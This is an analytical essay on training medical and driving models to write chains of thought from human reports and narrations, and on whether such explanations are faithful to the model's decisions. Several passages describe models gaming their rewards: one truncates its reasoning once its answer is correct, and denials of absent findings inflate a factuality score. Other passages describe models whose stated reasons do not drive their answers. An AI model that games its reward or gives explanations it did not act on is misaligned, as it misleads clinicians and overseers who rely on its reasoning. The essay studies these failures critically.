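# Training models to reason from reports and narrations written after the fact

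## Records, reasoning and what makes an explanation faithful

In a radiology report, a radiologist tells the referring doctor what an X-ray or scan shows. A driving narration is a caption for a stretch of dashcam video, describing what the car does and giving a reason. Both are records, meaning texts that people write to document a decision, usually after making it. AI developers train models on large numbers of such records, and often train a model to write similar text before its own diagnosis or manoeuvre, as if that text were the reasoning behind it. Part of the appeal is cost. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* that reports exist everywhere in healthcare, and that training on them reduces the need for expensive labelling by experts.

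A record gives a conclusion and a justification for it. It contains much less about how the writer got there.

### Two records and what is missing from them

*MAIRA-2* (2024), a paper on a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, includes a radiologist's report on a patient with a cough. Under "findings", the radiologist lists a moderately enlarged heart, an ill-defined opacity (a hazy white patch) at the base of the right lung, no large collection of fluid or air around the lungs, and a few incidental details such as surgical clips. Under "impression", the radiologist calls the opacity "concerning for pneumonia" and recommends repeating the X-ray after treatment. This layout is standard. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, define the findings as a description of the important aspects of the image, and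 the impression as a short summary of the most immediately relevant ones.

A radiologist may have reasoned in a different order from the report, which lists findings before the verdict and so looks like an argument from evidence to conclusion. The word "cough" on the referral may have suggested pneumonia before the image was on the screen.

Nor does the report show where the radiologist looked. To capture that, Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, had to put a radiologist in front of an eye tracker and record his gaze and dictation over 1,083 chest X-rays. They also withheld the reason for each examination. He then named pneumonia and heart failure much less often than the original reports on the same images did, while his mentions of lung opacity stayed consistent with them. The researchers put this down to the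 missing clinical information. If they are right, the step from "opacity" to "pneumonia" in a routine report often rests on the patient's history, or on a conversation with the treating doctor, and the findings section is silent about both. (Only one radiologist took part, so personal habit could account for some of the gap.)

Reports can also leave out possibilities the radiologist considered and dropped. The cough report contains no alternative to infection, though other radiologists sometimes write one down. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) observe that radiologists frequently omit parts of their reasoning to keep a report concise. A report may mention "congestive heart failure" but not the enlarged heart that commonly goes with it, so a reader cannot tell whether the heart was normal or the radiologist left the enlargement out.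 In *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, a radiologist compared 40 randomly chosen X-rays with their reports and listed visible findings that the reports lacked, including fluid around the lungs and emphysema. Most of the omissions were age-related changes or routine devices, but some mattered clinically. Some reports are very short. In the emergency-department study *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, the radiologists' median report was five words long, compared with 275 for MedGemma, one of the models tested.

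Radiologists do record their certainty, but coarsely, using hedges such as "concerning for", and they differ widely in how they read these hedges. Rabaey and colleagues asked six doctors which hedging phrase in each of 50 pairs expressed more certainty. The doctors' choices matched a ranking built with language models on between 66% and 86% of the pairs.

The driving record contains even less. Each entry in the dataset from *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) pairs a description, such as "the car slows down", with a justification, such as "because the light is red". It doesn't record where the driver was looking, whether they thought about driving through, whether they had already lifted their foot for the car in front, or how sure they were that they had to stop. The writer could not have supplied these details, because the writer was an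 online worker who watched the video and played the part of a driving instructor. Kim and colleagues call these texts "post-hoc rationalizations", but argue that they reflect the typical causes of what drivers do.

"After the fact" describes radiology reports less well, because radiologists dictate while they read the images, with the reason for the examination and earlier scans at hand, so looking, deciding and writing overlap (Johnson et al., *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*, 2019). *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) goes further and describes reports as documents that "reflect a step-by-step reasoning process". This is partly right, since the order of a report often follows a routine that radiologists use to inspect an image. But the same paper adds recordings of radiologists' gaze to the training data to capture their workflow, which suggests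 that the reports don't already contain it. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) lists a report's roles as clinical communication, legal record and diagnostic summary, among others, and none of these requires a transcript of anyone's thinking. How accurately people describe their own reasoning when they try to is a question for psychology.

### From record to chain of thought

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and that its developers present as the steps leading to that answer. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) denotes the question by *q*, the steps by *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₜ, and the answer by *a*. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. The steps are part of the model's input by the time it produces *a*, so they can influence the answer, but they do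 not necessarily do so.

The usual way to teach a model to write such steps is supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model that can already write, give it an input *x* (say, an X-ray) together with a target text made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and adjust the model so that the target becomes more probable. Formally, training minimizes

−Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model assigns high probability to each target token, given the input and the tokens before it. The target can be the report itself, with the findings in the place of the steps and the impression in the place of the answer. It can also be a longer text that developers derive from the report. The rules for doing this in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) include the instruction "Expand diagnostic reasoning, not visual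 detail". Some of the reasoning in the resulting training text is thus an addition that the radiologist never wrote.

Developers also distinguish outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer (such as whether a patient has pneumonia or whether a car should brake), from process supervision, which gives feedback on the intermediate steps. Fine-tuning on a record resembles process supervision because the target text contains steps and training penalizes the model for departing from them. But it judges each step by how closely it matches what the person wrote, regardless of whether that step played any part in the person's decision.

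### Faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale is any written reason for a decision, whoever wrote it and whether or not it is accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the plausibility of a model's rationale, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. Both terms also apply to people's rationales. For example, a radiologist's report is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually led the radiologist to the diagnosis.

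A rationalization is a rationale that someone writes to justify a decision that has already been made. It doesn't have to name the real causes, though it may happen to. If the driver did stop for the red light, the online worker's sentence is true, even though the worker was guessing.

Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and used to explain a model's decisions. They conclude that plausibility will dominate and that there is no guarantee of faithfulness. This seems right, because the training rewards text that resembles what people write. In their example, the generator explains a decision that another component has already made. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it could influence the answer, but training it to imitate human text doesn't ensure that it does.

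They also argue that people should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanation doesn't test faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights parts of its input as the supposed reasons for its output, choosing random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the output when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

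A result from Kim and colleagues points the same way. Their system had one network that controlled the car and another that wrote the explanations. In two versions they tied the writing network to the image regions that the controller attended to; in another they left it free to look wherever it liked, and called its output rationalization. Human judges rated the explanations for 250 stretches of video. They accepted 64.0% of the rationalizations, against 66.0% and 62.4% for the two tied versions, differences small enough to be chance. Yet in one clip the controller was attending to the vehicle in front while the untied network wrote "because it's turning to the right". (Attending to the same region is itself only weak evidence of faithfulness, but it is more than the untied network had.)

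Correct answers are no better as a guide to whether an explanation is faithful. Shen and colleagues had two experts label chains of thought from four language models. Of the 790 that ended in a correct answer, the experts judged 185 unfaithful; of the 393 that ended in a wrong one, they judged 189 faithful. So a model can reach a correct answer for reasons it does not give, or show the actual reasoning that led it to a wrong one. The exact counts deserve some caution because the experts relied on visible signs such as skipped steps, and Jacovi and Goldberg distrust this kind of human judgement.

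The alternative is an intervention test, in which we edit the model's input or its written reasoning and measure how the output changes. If the word "red" supposedly made the car brake, changing it to "green" should affect whether it brakes. Such tests seldom give a clear yes or no. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness to judge whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

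### Two separate questions

Training on records therefore raises the questions of whether the record describes the human's reasoning and whether the model's text describes or drives the model's decision.

A text drives a decision if changing the text would change the decision, and it describes a decision if it names what produced it. A text can do one without the other. For example, an accurate running commentary could describe a decision without influencing it. Either property would make the text useful to someone who wants to know why the model acted. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

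| | The model's text describes or drives its decision | The model's text does neither |
|---|---|---|
| **The record describes the human's reasoning** | A radiologist measures a nodule, applies a size rule and says so aloud while doing it. A model trained on such records writes down a measurement, and its advice changes when a tester edits the number. | The radiologist does the same. The model also writes down a measurement, but its advice depends on signs of age elsewhere in the image. Editing the number changes nothing. |
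| **The record does not describe the human's reasoning** | A driver brakes because the car in front brakes. An annotator, watching the video, writes "because the light is red". A model trained on such records writes that the light is red and brakes on the strength of that sentence. When a tester changes "red" to "green", it drives on. | The driver and the annotator do the same. The model writes that the light is red, but it brakes for the car in front, and would do so whatever colour it had written. |

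People tend to overlook the model at the lower left, which learned a step from a human rationalization and uses it to make its own decision. Its explanation is faithful, although the sentence it learned from was false about the driver. This makes the model easier to audit but doesn't make it a safe driver, because a model that has learned to brake for red lights may not react when the light is green and the car in front stops. The model at the lower right brakes for the same reason the human driver did, but neither of their explanations mentions that reason.

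Evidence that a record faithfully describes how its author reasoned cannot settle whether a model trained on it explains its own outputs faithfully, and the reverse is also true. Suppose two radiologists write identical reports on the same images. One honestly describes how she reached each diagnosis, while the other guesses from the referral note and fills in findings to fit. Fine-tuning uses only the images and the words, so the same training run on either set of reports produces the same model, whose text is equally faithful in both cases. Two different models can also learn to write the same findings from the same honest reports, while one relies on what it has written and the other goes straight from the image to the diagnosis. The two kinds of faithfulness could still be correlated in practice. For instance, a model may learn to rely less on the written steps if the record lacks the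 decisive cue.

### Who relies on the text

According to *Reason Like a Radiologist* (2025), clinicians use explanations to understand both a diagnosis and the anatomical and pathological reasoning behind it. Suppose a doctor sees that a model has described an opacity that isn't there. If the model based its diagnosis on that description, the doctor has found the error and can discount the diagnosis. If it didn't, deleting the description would leave the diagnosis and its actual basis unchanged.

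Kim and colleagues hope that explanations will help passengers accept self-driving cars, anticipate what the cars will do, and communicate with them. They concede that a rationalization can help with acceptance but is less useful for anticipation and communication. This creates a risk that passengers will trust a car they cannot predict. A regulator investigating a crash is in a similar position to the judge in an example from Jacovi and Goldberg. The judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in the judge's situation.

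All of these readers need to know whether the text is faithful to the model. People who want to study expert judgement, and trainees who hope to learn it from the model's output, have more reason to care whether the original record was faithful to its human author. A developer who claims that a model reasons the way a radiologist does needs to answer both questions.

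## How reports and narrations are turned into chains of thought

A developer who wants a model to write out diagnostic reasoning needs many examples of such reasoning, but examples from another model may contain findings that are not in the image. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ChestX-Reasoner* that hospitals' archives of reports solve this problem. They say radiologists work systematically, picking out abnormalities, combining them with what they know about the patient, and inferring a diagnosis. Radiologists then follow clinical standards by writing the report in the same order, from findings to impression. On this view, the reports already contain reasoning that an expert has vouched for, and developers only have to extract it.

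Much of this holds even if the report is a poor guide to what the radiologist was thinking. The radiologist looked at the image, so the findings are more likely to be true than those of a general-purpose model. They are also relevant to the impression, since an opacity is evidence for pneumonia whether the radiologist noticed it first or last. A model that learns to write such findings may learn which ones are evidence for which diagnoses, and that would be enough for a hospital that only wants better diagnoses. But Fan and colleagues also claim that the mined text reflects the steps radiologists follow, and whether it does depends on how radiologists produce their reports.

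### Mining a report for steps

Fan and colleagues start from about 1.2 million questions about chest X-rays, with answers. Some ask whether a disease is present, some offer four diseases or combinations of findings to choose from, some ask for every abnormality, and some ask whether a condition has worsened since an earlier image. For about 60,000 questions they also produce reasoning, using OpenAI's model GPT-4o:

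1. GPT-4o receives the question, the correct answer and the radiologist's report. It drafts a plan of the observations that would lead to that answer.
2. It looks up each item of the plan in the report. If the report doesn't mention an item, GPT-4o fills in "normal" or "no disease", on the assumption that physicians do not leave abnormal findings out of their reports.
3. It joins the plan and the observations into continuous prose and smooths the logic.

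The radiologist therefore contributes only facts, and only in the second step. GPT-4o, which is given the answer, determines what to check, in what order, and how one observation supports the next. The answer is hindsight information, meaning facts that the writer of a rationale has but that nobody had when the decision had to be made.

The rule about omissions is also risky. Rabaey and colleagues observed that radiologists leave out findings, such as the enlarged heart that often accompanies heart failure. If GPT-4o's plan calls for heart size and the report mentions only heart failure, the rule can add a normal heart size to the training text even if the heart was enlarged.

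One published example asks whether an X-ray shows cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The mined text explains the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest and is normally below 0.5. It then says that the heart "appears mildly enlarged", which suggests that the ratio "likely exceeds" the threshold. Someone using the ratio would measure it and then decide whether the heart was enlarged, but GPT-4o starts from the enlarged heart and guesses the ratio. The trained model, ChestX-Reasoner, does the same when it answers this question. It writes that the enlarged outline of the heart confirms an increased ratio, but gives no measurement. Its output receives a perfect score for factuality.

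In a second, worse example, the correct option lists a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), an enlarged heart, lung opacity, edema (fluid in the lungs) and support devices. In the mined reasoning, the mediastinum and heart are normal, the lungs have no significant opacity, edema is unlikely, and a catheter is in place, but the conclusion is still the option listing all five. GPT-4o probably took the steps from the report and the conclusion from an answer key that contradicted it. ChestX-Reasoner's own output for this image also rules out a widened mediastinum and an enlarged heart, yet the paper records its choice as the option that includes them.

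One example can't show how common this is, but the quality filter would not reliably catch it. Fan and colleagues discard any mined text in which an observation conflicts with the report, and here each observation may well agree with the report while contradicting the answer.

Some of the mined texts also describe a search that nobody recorded. One comparison of two X-rays includes the words "Upon carefully comparing the images, I notice". According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-4o worked from the question, the answer and the report, so it reconstructed the comparison from text.

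### Scoring the steps against the report

To measure reasoning, Fan and colleagues introduce RadRScore. GPT-4o extracts the clinical observations from three texts: the model's reasoning (call this set *M*), the radiologist's report (*R*) and the mined reference reasoning (*G*). The score has three components:

- Factuality: *R*_f = |*M* ∩ *R*| / |*M*|, the share of the model's observations that match the report.
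- Completeness: *R*_c = |*G* ∩ *M*| / |*G*|, the share of the reference observations that the model also makes.
- Effectiveness: *R*_e = |*M* ∩ *G*| / |*M*|, the share of the model's observations that belong to the reference.

RadRScore is their average, (*R*_f + *R*_c + *R*_e) / 3.

The omission rule also applies here, so if the model calls something normal and the report doesn't mention it, the statement counts as factual. Suppose a model invents a fracture and adds "no pneumothorax", "no effusion" and "no mass", none of which the report mentions. The three denials raise its factuality from zero to 3/4.

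Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on questions with and without mined reasoning. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own outputs and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. For each question ChestX-Reasoner writes eight outputs, and the software compares each output's reward with the average of the eight. Where a report is available, the reward is

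*r* = *R*_format + *R*_answer + *R*_f.

The first term is 1 if the output has the required layout. The second is 1 if the chosen option is correct, or a similarity score for open-ended questions. The third is the factuality component of RadRScore, so training directly rewards one third of the measure that Fan and colleagues then use to evaluate the model's reasoning.

ChestX-Reasoner reached a RadRScore of 0.531, compared with 0.349 for Qwen2VL-7B, the general-purpose model it started from. GPT-4o scored 0.472 and the best of the other medical models 0.367. To see where the gain came from, Fan and colleagues trained several variants. Reinforcement learning on answers alone gave 0.343, slightly below the starting point. Fine-tuning on the mined texts alone gave 0.423. Both stages together, but without the factuality reward, gave 0.512, and adding that reward gave 0.525. (This last figure is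 for the same final model that scores 0.531 in the main comparison. The paper does not explain the difference.)

The factuality reward thus added 0.013 to RadRScore. Because RadRScore averages three components, a rise of 0.039 in factuality alone would account for the whole gain. Fan and colleagues conclude that process supervision is "essential for reasoning ability", but such a small gain in a measure that includes the reward is weak support for that claim. Most of the improvement came earlier, from imitating the mined texts and learning from a much larger set of answers.

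The score is still useful despite this circularity. At test time the model is given the image but not the report, so closer agreement with the report means that it describes new images more as a radiologist would, or at least has learned which findings usually go together. Either way, it reports fewer abnormalities that aren't there, which matters to doctors. Radiologists also reviewed the mined test texts alongside the images and gave them average ratings between 7.25 and 7.97 for factuality, completeness and effectiveness, on a scale from −10 to 10. They were judging whether the observations were true and relevant, not whether any radiologist had reasoned that way.

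RadRScore measures only whether the model mentions the right findings. Its formulas compare sets, which have no order, so a model could state its diagnosis before its observations, or list the observations backwards, and get the same score. The formulas also don't account for words like "because" and "therefore", so ChestX-Reasoner can get full marks for factuality with the inverted argument about the heart.

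The results suggest that a model can answer diagnosis questions correctly without first writing out findings the way a report does. CheXagent-3B, a medical model trained on 8.5 million samples, had a reasoning score near zero on every task, yet its accuracy on the diagnosis questions was comparable to ChestX-Reasoner's. This is not a clean comparison, because CheXagent-3B had far more training data.

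Fan and colleagues report that the mined texts had a factuality of 0.82 before filtering, against 0.60 for reasoning by GPT-4o and 0.59 for a larger Qwen model, and they present this as evidence of high quality. The comparison needs care because the mined texts were written from the report, while GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model apparently had only the image. One would expect text derived from a report to agree with it. It is more surprising that 18% of the observations in the mined texts did not match the report, even with the report in the prompt.

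### Adding hesitation to a known answer

In *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning*, Luo, He and colleagues (2025) wanted training texts that read like a doctor thinking, unlike ChestX-Reasoner's, which read like textbook explanations. They give a teacher model the X-ray and the finished report and ask it to "generate an appropriate thought process". The teacher writes several steps of "inner thinking", a conclusion and a verification. If the conclusion is wrong, the software randomly picks one of four prompts telling the teacher to backtrack, explore a new path, verify or correct. Each prompt also includes the claim that a person has manually reviewed the conclusion and found it false, although in the published algorithm an automatic verifier does this check. Luo and colleagues drop the case after three failed attempts.

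A final prompt has the teacher rewrite the result as natural, conversational thought, with transitions such as "hmm", "oh" and "wait". A larger model then keeps only the texts consistent with the report.

Some of the backtracking is real in a limited sense, because the teacher sometimes failed the check and tried again, but it had the correct report in its prompt throughout. A "wait" in the finished text is a stylistic choice and need not mean that a person or model noticed something in the image and changed course.

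This can produce flawed reasoning, as the trained model, DiagCoT, shows. Asked to label one X-ray, it writes that the mediastinum "looks okay overall", that the pleural spaces around the lungs look clear, and that there is no sign of a big effusion (a collection of fluid). It never mentions consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) or atelectasis (partial collapse). Its answer then correctly includes an enlarged mediastinum, pleural effusion, consolidation and atelectasis, but the written steps did not lead to these labels. The same text puts the tip of a breathing tube 35 cm above the point where the windpipe divides and calls this "a bit high", though a windpipe is about a third of that length. In another example, DiagCoT writes that a chest is normal and that this matches what it has seen "in other reports". It may have picked up this phrase from the teacher, which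 did have a report to compare with.

The stage that teaches chains of thought improved the final reports. In reinforcement learning, Luo and colleagues reward DiagCoT for following the required layout and for overlap in wording with the radiologist's report. It scored 0.326 on BLEU-1, a measure of shared words, with all three stages of training, and 0.282 without the chain-of-thought stage. So these texts can be useful training material even when they give a false account of how the answer was reached. The evidence on diagnosis is weaker. The abstract gives an AUC of 0.76 for disease classification (where 0.5 is chance), but the detailed results average 0.628, practically the same as CheXagent's 0.627.

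### Driving explanations from people who watched the video

Driving datasets raise the same problem in a simpler form, because the online workers who play the driving instructor are explaining someone else's decision. The workers who annotated BDD-X, Kim and colleagues' dataset, knew US driving rules and worked through 6,984 dashcam videos, over 77 hours of driving. A typical video lasts 40 seconds and contains three or four actions. For each action, the worker marked the start and end and typed what the driver did in one box and why in another. Workers could pause the video and move backward and forward through it, so they could see a car brake, watch a pedestrian step out a few seconds later, and go back to write that the driver had braked for the pedestrian.

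Kim and colleagues themselves call these texts rationalizations. They doubt that drivers could be asked to justify all their actions, so they rely instead on the visible scene. For example, a driver who turns right at a right-turn sign probably did so because of the sign.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether workers agreed with each other by having two of them annotate each of 998 videos. They compared the texts with CIDEr, which measures shared phrasing and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. Justifications of the same event scored 97, compared with 28 for randomly paired ones. This agreement is some evidence that the workers picked up something in the scene. But much of a justification follows from the action alone. In 165 clips, the two workers had described the action in identical words, and their justifications scored 201. When Kim and colleagues replaced one of these justifications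 with one from a different video that had the same action description, the score was still 137. Someone who knows only that "the car slows down" can often correctly guess "because the light is red", and a model can learn to do the same.

The network that wrote explanations in the same paper had no role in driving. Kim and colleagues trained the controller first, then froze it and fed its outputs to the writing network, so the writing network's input included the action it had to explain. They tied the writing network to the controller's attention in two ways. The "strongly aligned" version worked directly from the image regions that the controller attended to. The "weakly aligned" version had its own attention, but training penalized differences between that attention and the controller's.

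Human judges could hardly tell the strongly or weakly aligned versions from the unconstrained one, but the best aligned versions scored higher when their explanations were compared automatically with the workers' texts. On a variant of CIDEr, the unconstrained version scored 62.0, the best strongly aligned version 66.1 and the best weakly aligned version 69.5. On BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, the scores were 6.5, 7.1 and 7.3 respectively.

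Kim and colleagues also varied a setting that forces the controller to concentrate on fewer regions of the image. The best aligned versions used a high value of this setting, while the only unconstrained version in the comparison had it switched off. With the setting off for all three, the gaps were smaller, with CIDEr scores of 62.0, 62.2 and 64.2. Part of the reported advantage may therefore come from the more concentrated attention.

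A higher score also doesn't measure how well an explanation describes the controller, because the reference texts are observers' guesses about a human driver. Kim and colleagues conclude only that tying explanations to the controller makes them more plausible to people. It is mildly encouraging that this constraint didn't make the explanations worse, because a network free to attend to whatever people look at might have written more human-sounding reasons.

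### Labels that hide the future

Seven years later, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticizes the driving datasets that developers had built in the meantime, many of them with the help of language models. The paper describes a driving VLA, short for vision-language-action model, which takes camera images, writes text and outputs a path for the car. Its complaints about earlier labels fall under three heads:

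- Many describe behaviour vaguely. A label telling the driver to "be cautious" doesn't specify whether to brake, steer or carry on.
- Many give superficial reasons, such as sunny weather or a wide road, which have no direct bearing on what the car did.
- Some cite events that had not happened yet, because the annotator, human or machine, had seen the whole clip.

The last problem, which the paper calls causal confusion, is the most serious for training. When the model makes a decision, it has information only about the past. If the target text mentions a pedestrian who appears two seconds after the decision, the model can only learn to guess that pedestrians will appear, or to write about things it can't see.

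NVIDIA's alternative is a set of labelling rules called Chain of Causation. Annotators label only clips in which the car makes a clear decision. Where the car reacts to an event, they choose a keyframe about half a second before the car's behaviour changes. In the first stage, they list whatever might influence the decision, using only the two seconds before the keyframe. In the second stage, they also see the following six seconds. They choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list (such as yielding, following the car ahead or changing lanes), and write a short explanation that cites only factors from the first stage, plus the route or traffic rules where relevant. If they can't find a cause in those first two seconds, they must mark it as unobserved. A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors check 10–20% of them again.

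One of the checking rules says that annotators must prefer the immediate cause of a driver's action to background conditions. In the paper's example, a stopped car ahead takes precedence over a red light when the driver is not first in the queue. This makes annotators less likely to write about the red light when the driver braked for the car in front, but they are still choosing a cause as observers, without asking the driver.

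The time window also has drawbacks. A driver may slow down because of a roadworks sign seen ten seconds earlier, and the annotator must then find another cause in the last two seconds or mark the cause as unobserved. The driver may also have already decided to brake half a second before the car starts to slow. The rules exclude future events from the evidence, but annotators still know the most important piece of hindsight information, the driver's decision, and their task is to find a cause for it.

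Human-verified labels are meant to make up about 10% of the dataset, which has 700,000 clips. NVIDIA labelled the rest with language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which received the video, the car's path and a list of its movements. It prompted the models to take their evidence from the two seconds of history and to use the future only to determine the decision. This is a weaker safeguard than the one for human annotators, who can complete the first stage before watching the rest of the clip, because the models have the whole clip in their input.

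NVIDIA then used GPT-5 to grade the labels with true-or-false questions about the decision, the causal factors and the link between them. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form ones. As with ChestX-Reasoner, the same model helped produce the texts and judged them. But here NVIDIA compared the automatic grades with human ones and found 92% agreement, which makes the result more credible as a measure of whether the stated causes make sense to people.

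A better test is whether the labels improve driving. NVIDIA fine-tuned the same model on the same clips in three ways: on paths alone, on paths with short descriptions of the car's movements, and on paths with Chain of Causation texts. It then measured the average distance between the path the driver took over the next six seconds and the closest of the model's six predicted paths. In difficult scenarios, this error was 0.994 m with paths alone, 0.928 m with movement descriptions and 0.868 m with Chain of Causation texts. About half of the improvement therefore came from having the model name its movements, without any reasons. The results on ordinary clips were less consistent. For the smaller model without route information, the error was slightly higher with movement descriptions (0.988 m) than with paths alone (0.971 m), but fell to 0.955 m with Chain of Causation texts.

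So the explanations contain information that helps the model predict what drivers do. This is a stronger result than agreement with a reference text, because the path comes from the driver, not an annotator. The result doesn't show whether the model drives better because it writes the reasons or because learning to write them taught it to notice the right things. According to the paper, imitating the labels is also not enough. After fine-tuning, the model could cite causes that were not in the scene or describe one action and take another, so NVIDIA later added a reward for consistency between text and path.

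### Asking experts to speak while they work

Some developers have tried to capture reasoning as it happens by recording people who talk while doing a task, a method psychologists call think-aloud. Wayve, a British self-driving company, used this idea for LINGO-1 (2023), a model that comments on driving and answers questions about it. Part of its training data was commentary that expert drivers spoke as they drove. Unlike the BDD-X workers, these drivers were explaining their own decisions and could not see what would happen next. Their commentary may still lag behind their decisions, and a driver who has to keep talking will mention what is easy to put into words.

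Published clinical case reports are a less direct source. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) draws on them for more than 14,000 diagnostic cases, each paired with the clinicians' stated reasons for the diagnosis. Case reports justify a diagnosis more fully than routine radiology reports do, because their writers want to teach and often discuss the alternatives they rejected. They are probably also more polished, since the writers already know the final diagnosis and can arrange the story so that each clue points towards it. Journals also favour unusual cases.

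The most thorough attempt in radiology is by Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*. They asked experienced radiologists to voice as many of their observations, hypotheses, doubts and alternative diagnoses as they could while reading chest X-rays. Each case produced 7 to 12 minutes of audio, which came to one or two pages of text. In the published example, the radiologist suspects a small effusion on the left. The radiologist later wonders whether fluid around the heart is making the heart look larger, a thought that a routine report might well leave out, and adds that an X-ray can't easily confirm this.

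Even these recordings were guided and edited. Myronenko and colleagues recommended an order for inspecting the anatomy, so the sequence may reflect the guidelines more than the radiologist's habits. Software corrected the transcripts and translated any that weren't in English. The radiologists could edit their text afterwards, or delete a passage and record it again. Still, these texts are much closer to a record of thinking than anything a developer could extract from an archive.

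But there were only 100 of these recordings, and Myronenko and colleagues wanted far more training data. They gave a language model some of the recordings as examples and had it rewrite about 100,000 ordinary hospital reports in the same style. The first stage of training used the rewritten reports and follow-up questions and answers generated from them. This training data took its style from the radiologists' recordings, but its content came from the hospital reports and the language model.

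The paper prints one report next to its rewritten version. The original's five sentences describe a small pneumothorax (air around the lung) on the right, a chest tube, a small effusion with an opacity beside it, an enlarged heart, and a clear left side. The new version runs to about a page. It adds that the windpipe and main airways are open, that there is no free air under the diaphragm, and that the collarbones, shoulder blades and ribs are normal, none of which is in the original. The language model evidently added these findings because its instructions asked it to comment on the absence of abnormalities as well as their presence. The instructions also told it to remove all references to earlier examinations, although radiologists routinely compare new images with old ones. Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that the added text brings in noise such as "mild speculation", and expect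 volume and variety to make up for it. That may be true for diagnostic accuracy, but it does little for their stated aim of learning "how experts reason", because a confident sentence about a rib that the radiologist never mentioned does not record the radiologist's thinking, even noisily.

Two radiologists tested the finished model, NV-Reason-CXR-3B, on ten cases. For abnormal cases, the average time to read the image and submit a report fell from about 5.5 minutes to about 2.5, and the radiologists said that the reasoning made them more confident. With so few readers and cases, these results are only suggestive. The version with reasoning also came with a finished report that the radiologists could copy and edit, which could explain much of the time saved. The paper calls the model's rationales "faithful", but the questionnaire covered correctness, speed and trust, so the answers are evidence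 about whether the rationales are plausible and the product is useful.

A detail from the second stage of training tells us more about the role of the text. Here Myronenko and colleagues rewarded the model for the overlap between its final list of abnormalities and the correct one, and for using the right layout. The model quickly learned to cut its reasoning short once the list was correct, and skipped the normal observations about airways, bones and heart. To stop this, they added a penalty for any output of length *L* below 400 tokens:

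*r*_len = min(0, (*L* − 400) / 400).

For example, a 200-token output loses half a point, while a perfect list earns one point. Myronenko and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that radiologists are supposed to check everything, even in a healthy patient, which is a good reason to want the longer text. But if the model had needed those observations to find the abnormalities, the reward for a correct list should have been enough to make it keep them.

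## What a model can learn from a record in theory

Myronenko and colleagues' model cut its reasoning short. Fine-tuning on records prevents this because the record's text is part of the target, so a model that skips it gets a worse score. But the answer doesn't necessarily depend on the text, and a small formal model shows why.

### The set-up

A person looks at an input *x*, such as an X-ray or the camera images up to the moment of a decision, and reasons about it. This reasoning, *z*, stays in the person's head and leads to a decision *y*. Afterwards, somebody writes the record *r* using *x*, *y*, hindsight information *h* (such as what happened later in the video), and also *z* if the writer made the decision. The online workers who explained other people's driving had no access to *z*.

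So people produce *z*, then *y*, then *r*. The model has to produce *r* first and *y* second. For one training example, the loss is

*L* = −log *p*(*r* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*).

This is the fine-tuning loss given earlier, split at the point where the record ends and the decision begins.

The first term gets smaller as the model gets better at predicting what writers write. The training data contain neither *z* nor *h*, so the lowest average loss goes to a model that writes each possible record as often as people write it for that input:

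*p*(*r* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*z*, *y*, *h* | *x*) · *p*(*r* | *x*, *z*, *y*, *h*),

where the sum runs over every combination of *z*, *y* and *h*. Very different kinds of human reasoning can add up to the same total. This is why the two radiologists with identical reports, one honest and one guessing, would produce the same model.

The second term rewards the model for predicting the decision given both the input and the record, but the loss doesn't require it to compute *y* from *r*. If *x* alone determines *y*, because every driver stops in a scene like this one, a model that ignores *r* can bring the second term down to zero. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point about chains of thought in general, that a model trained to produce the reasoning that led to an answer can still reach the answer in another way. Readers nevertheless tend to assume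 that text accompanying a process describes that process.

### A braking example

Here is an invented example. A driving log contains 100 stops. In every one of them a car ahead is braking, and in 80 a red light is also visible. Annotators name the light whenever they see it, and otherwise write "the car ahead is braking". The log also contains plenty of ordinary driving with no red light and nobody braking, where the driver carries on and the annotator writes "the road is clear". (Without these clips, a model could fit the log by braking all the time.)

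Suppose a model brakes only for the car ahead and uses its ability to recognise red lights only for writing. It gets all 100 actions and all 100 sentences right, so its loss is as low as possible. Yet 80 of its sentences name a cue it did not use to choose its action. Given a red light and no car ahead, it writes "the light is red" but keeps driving.

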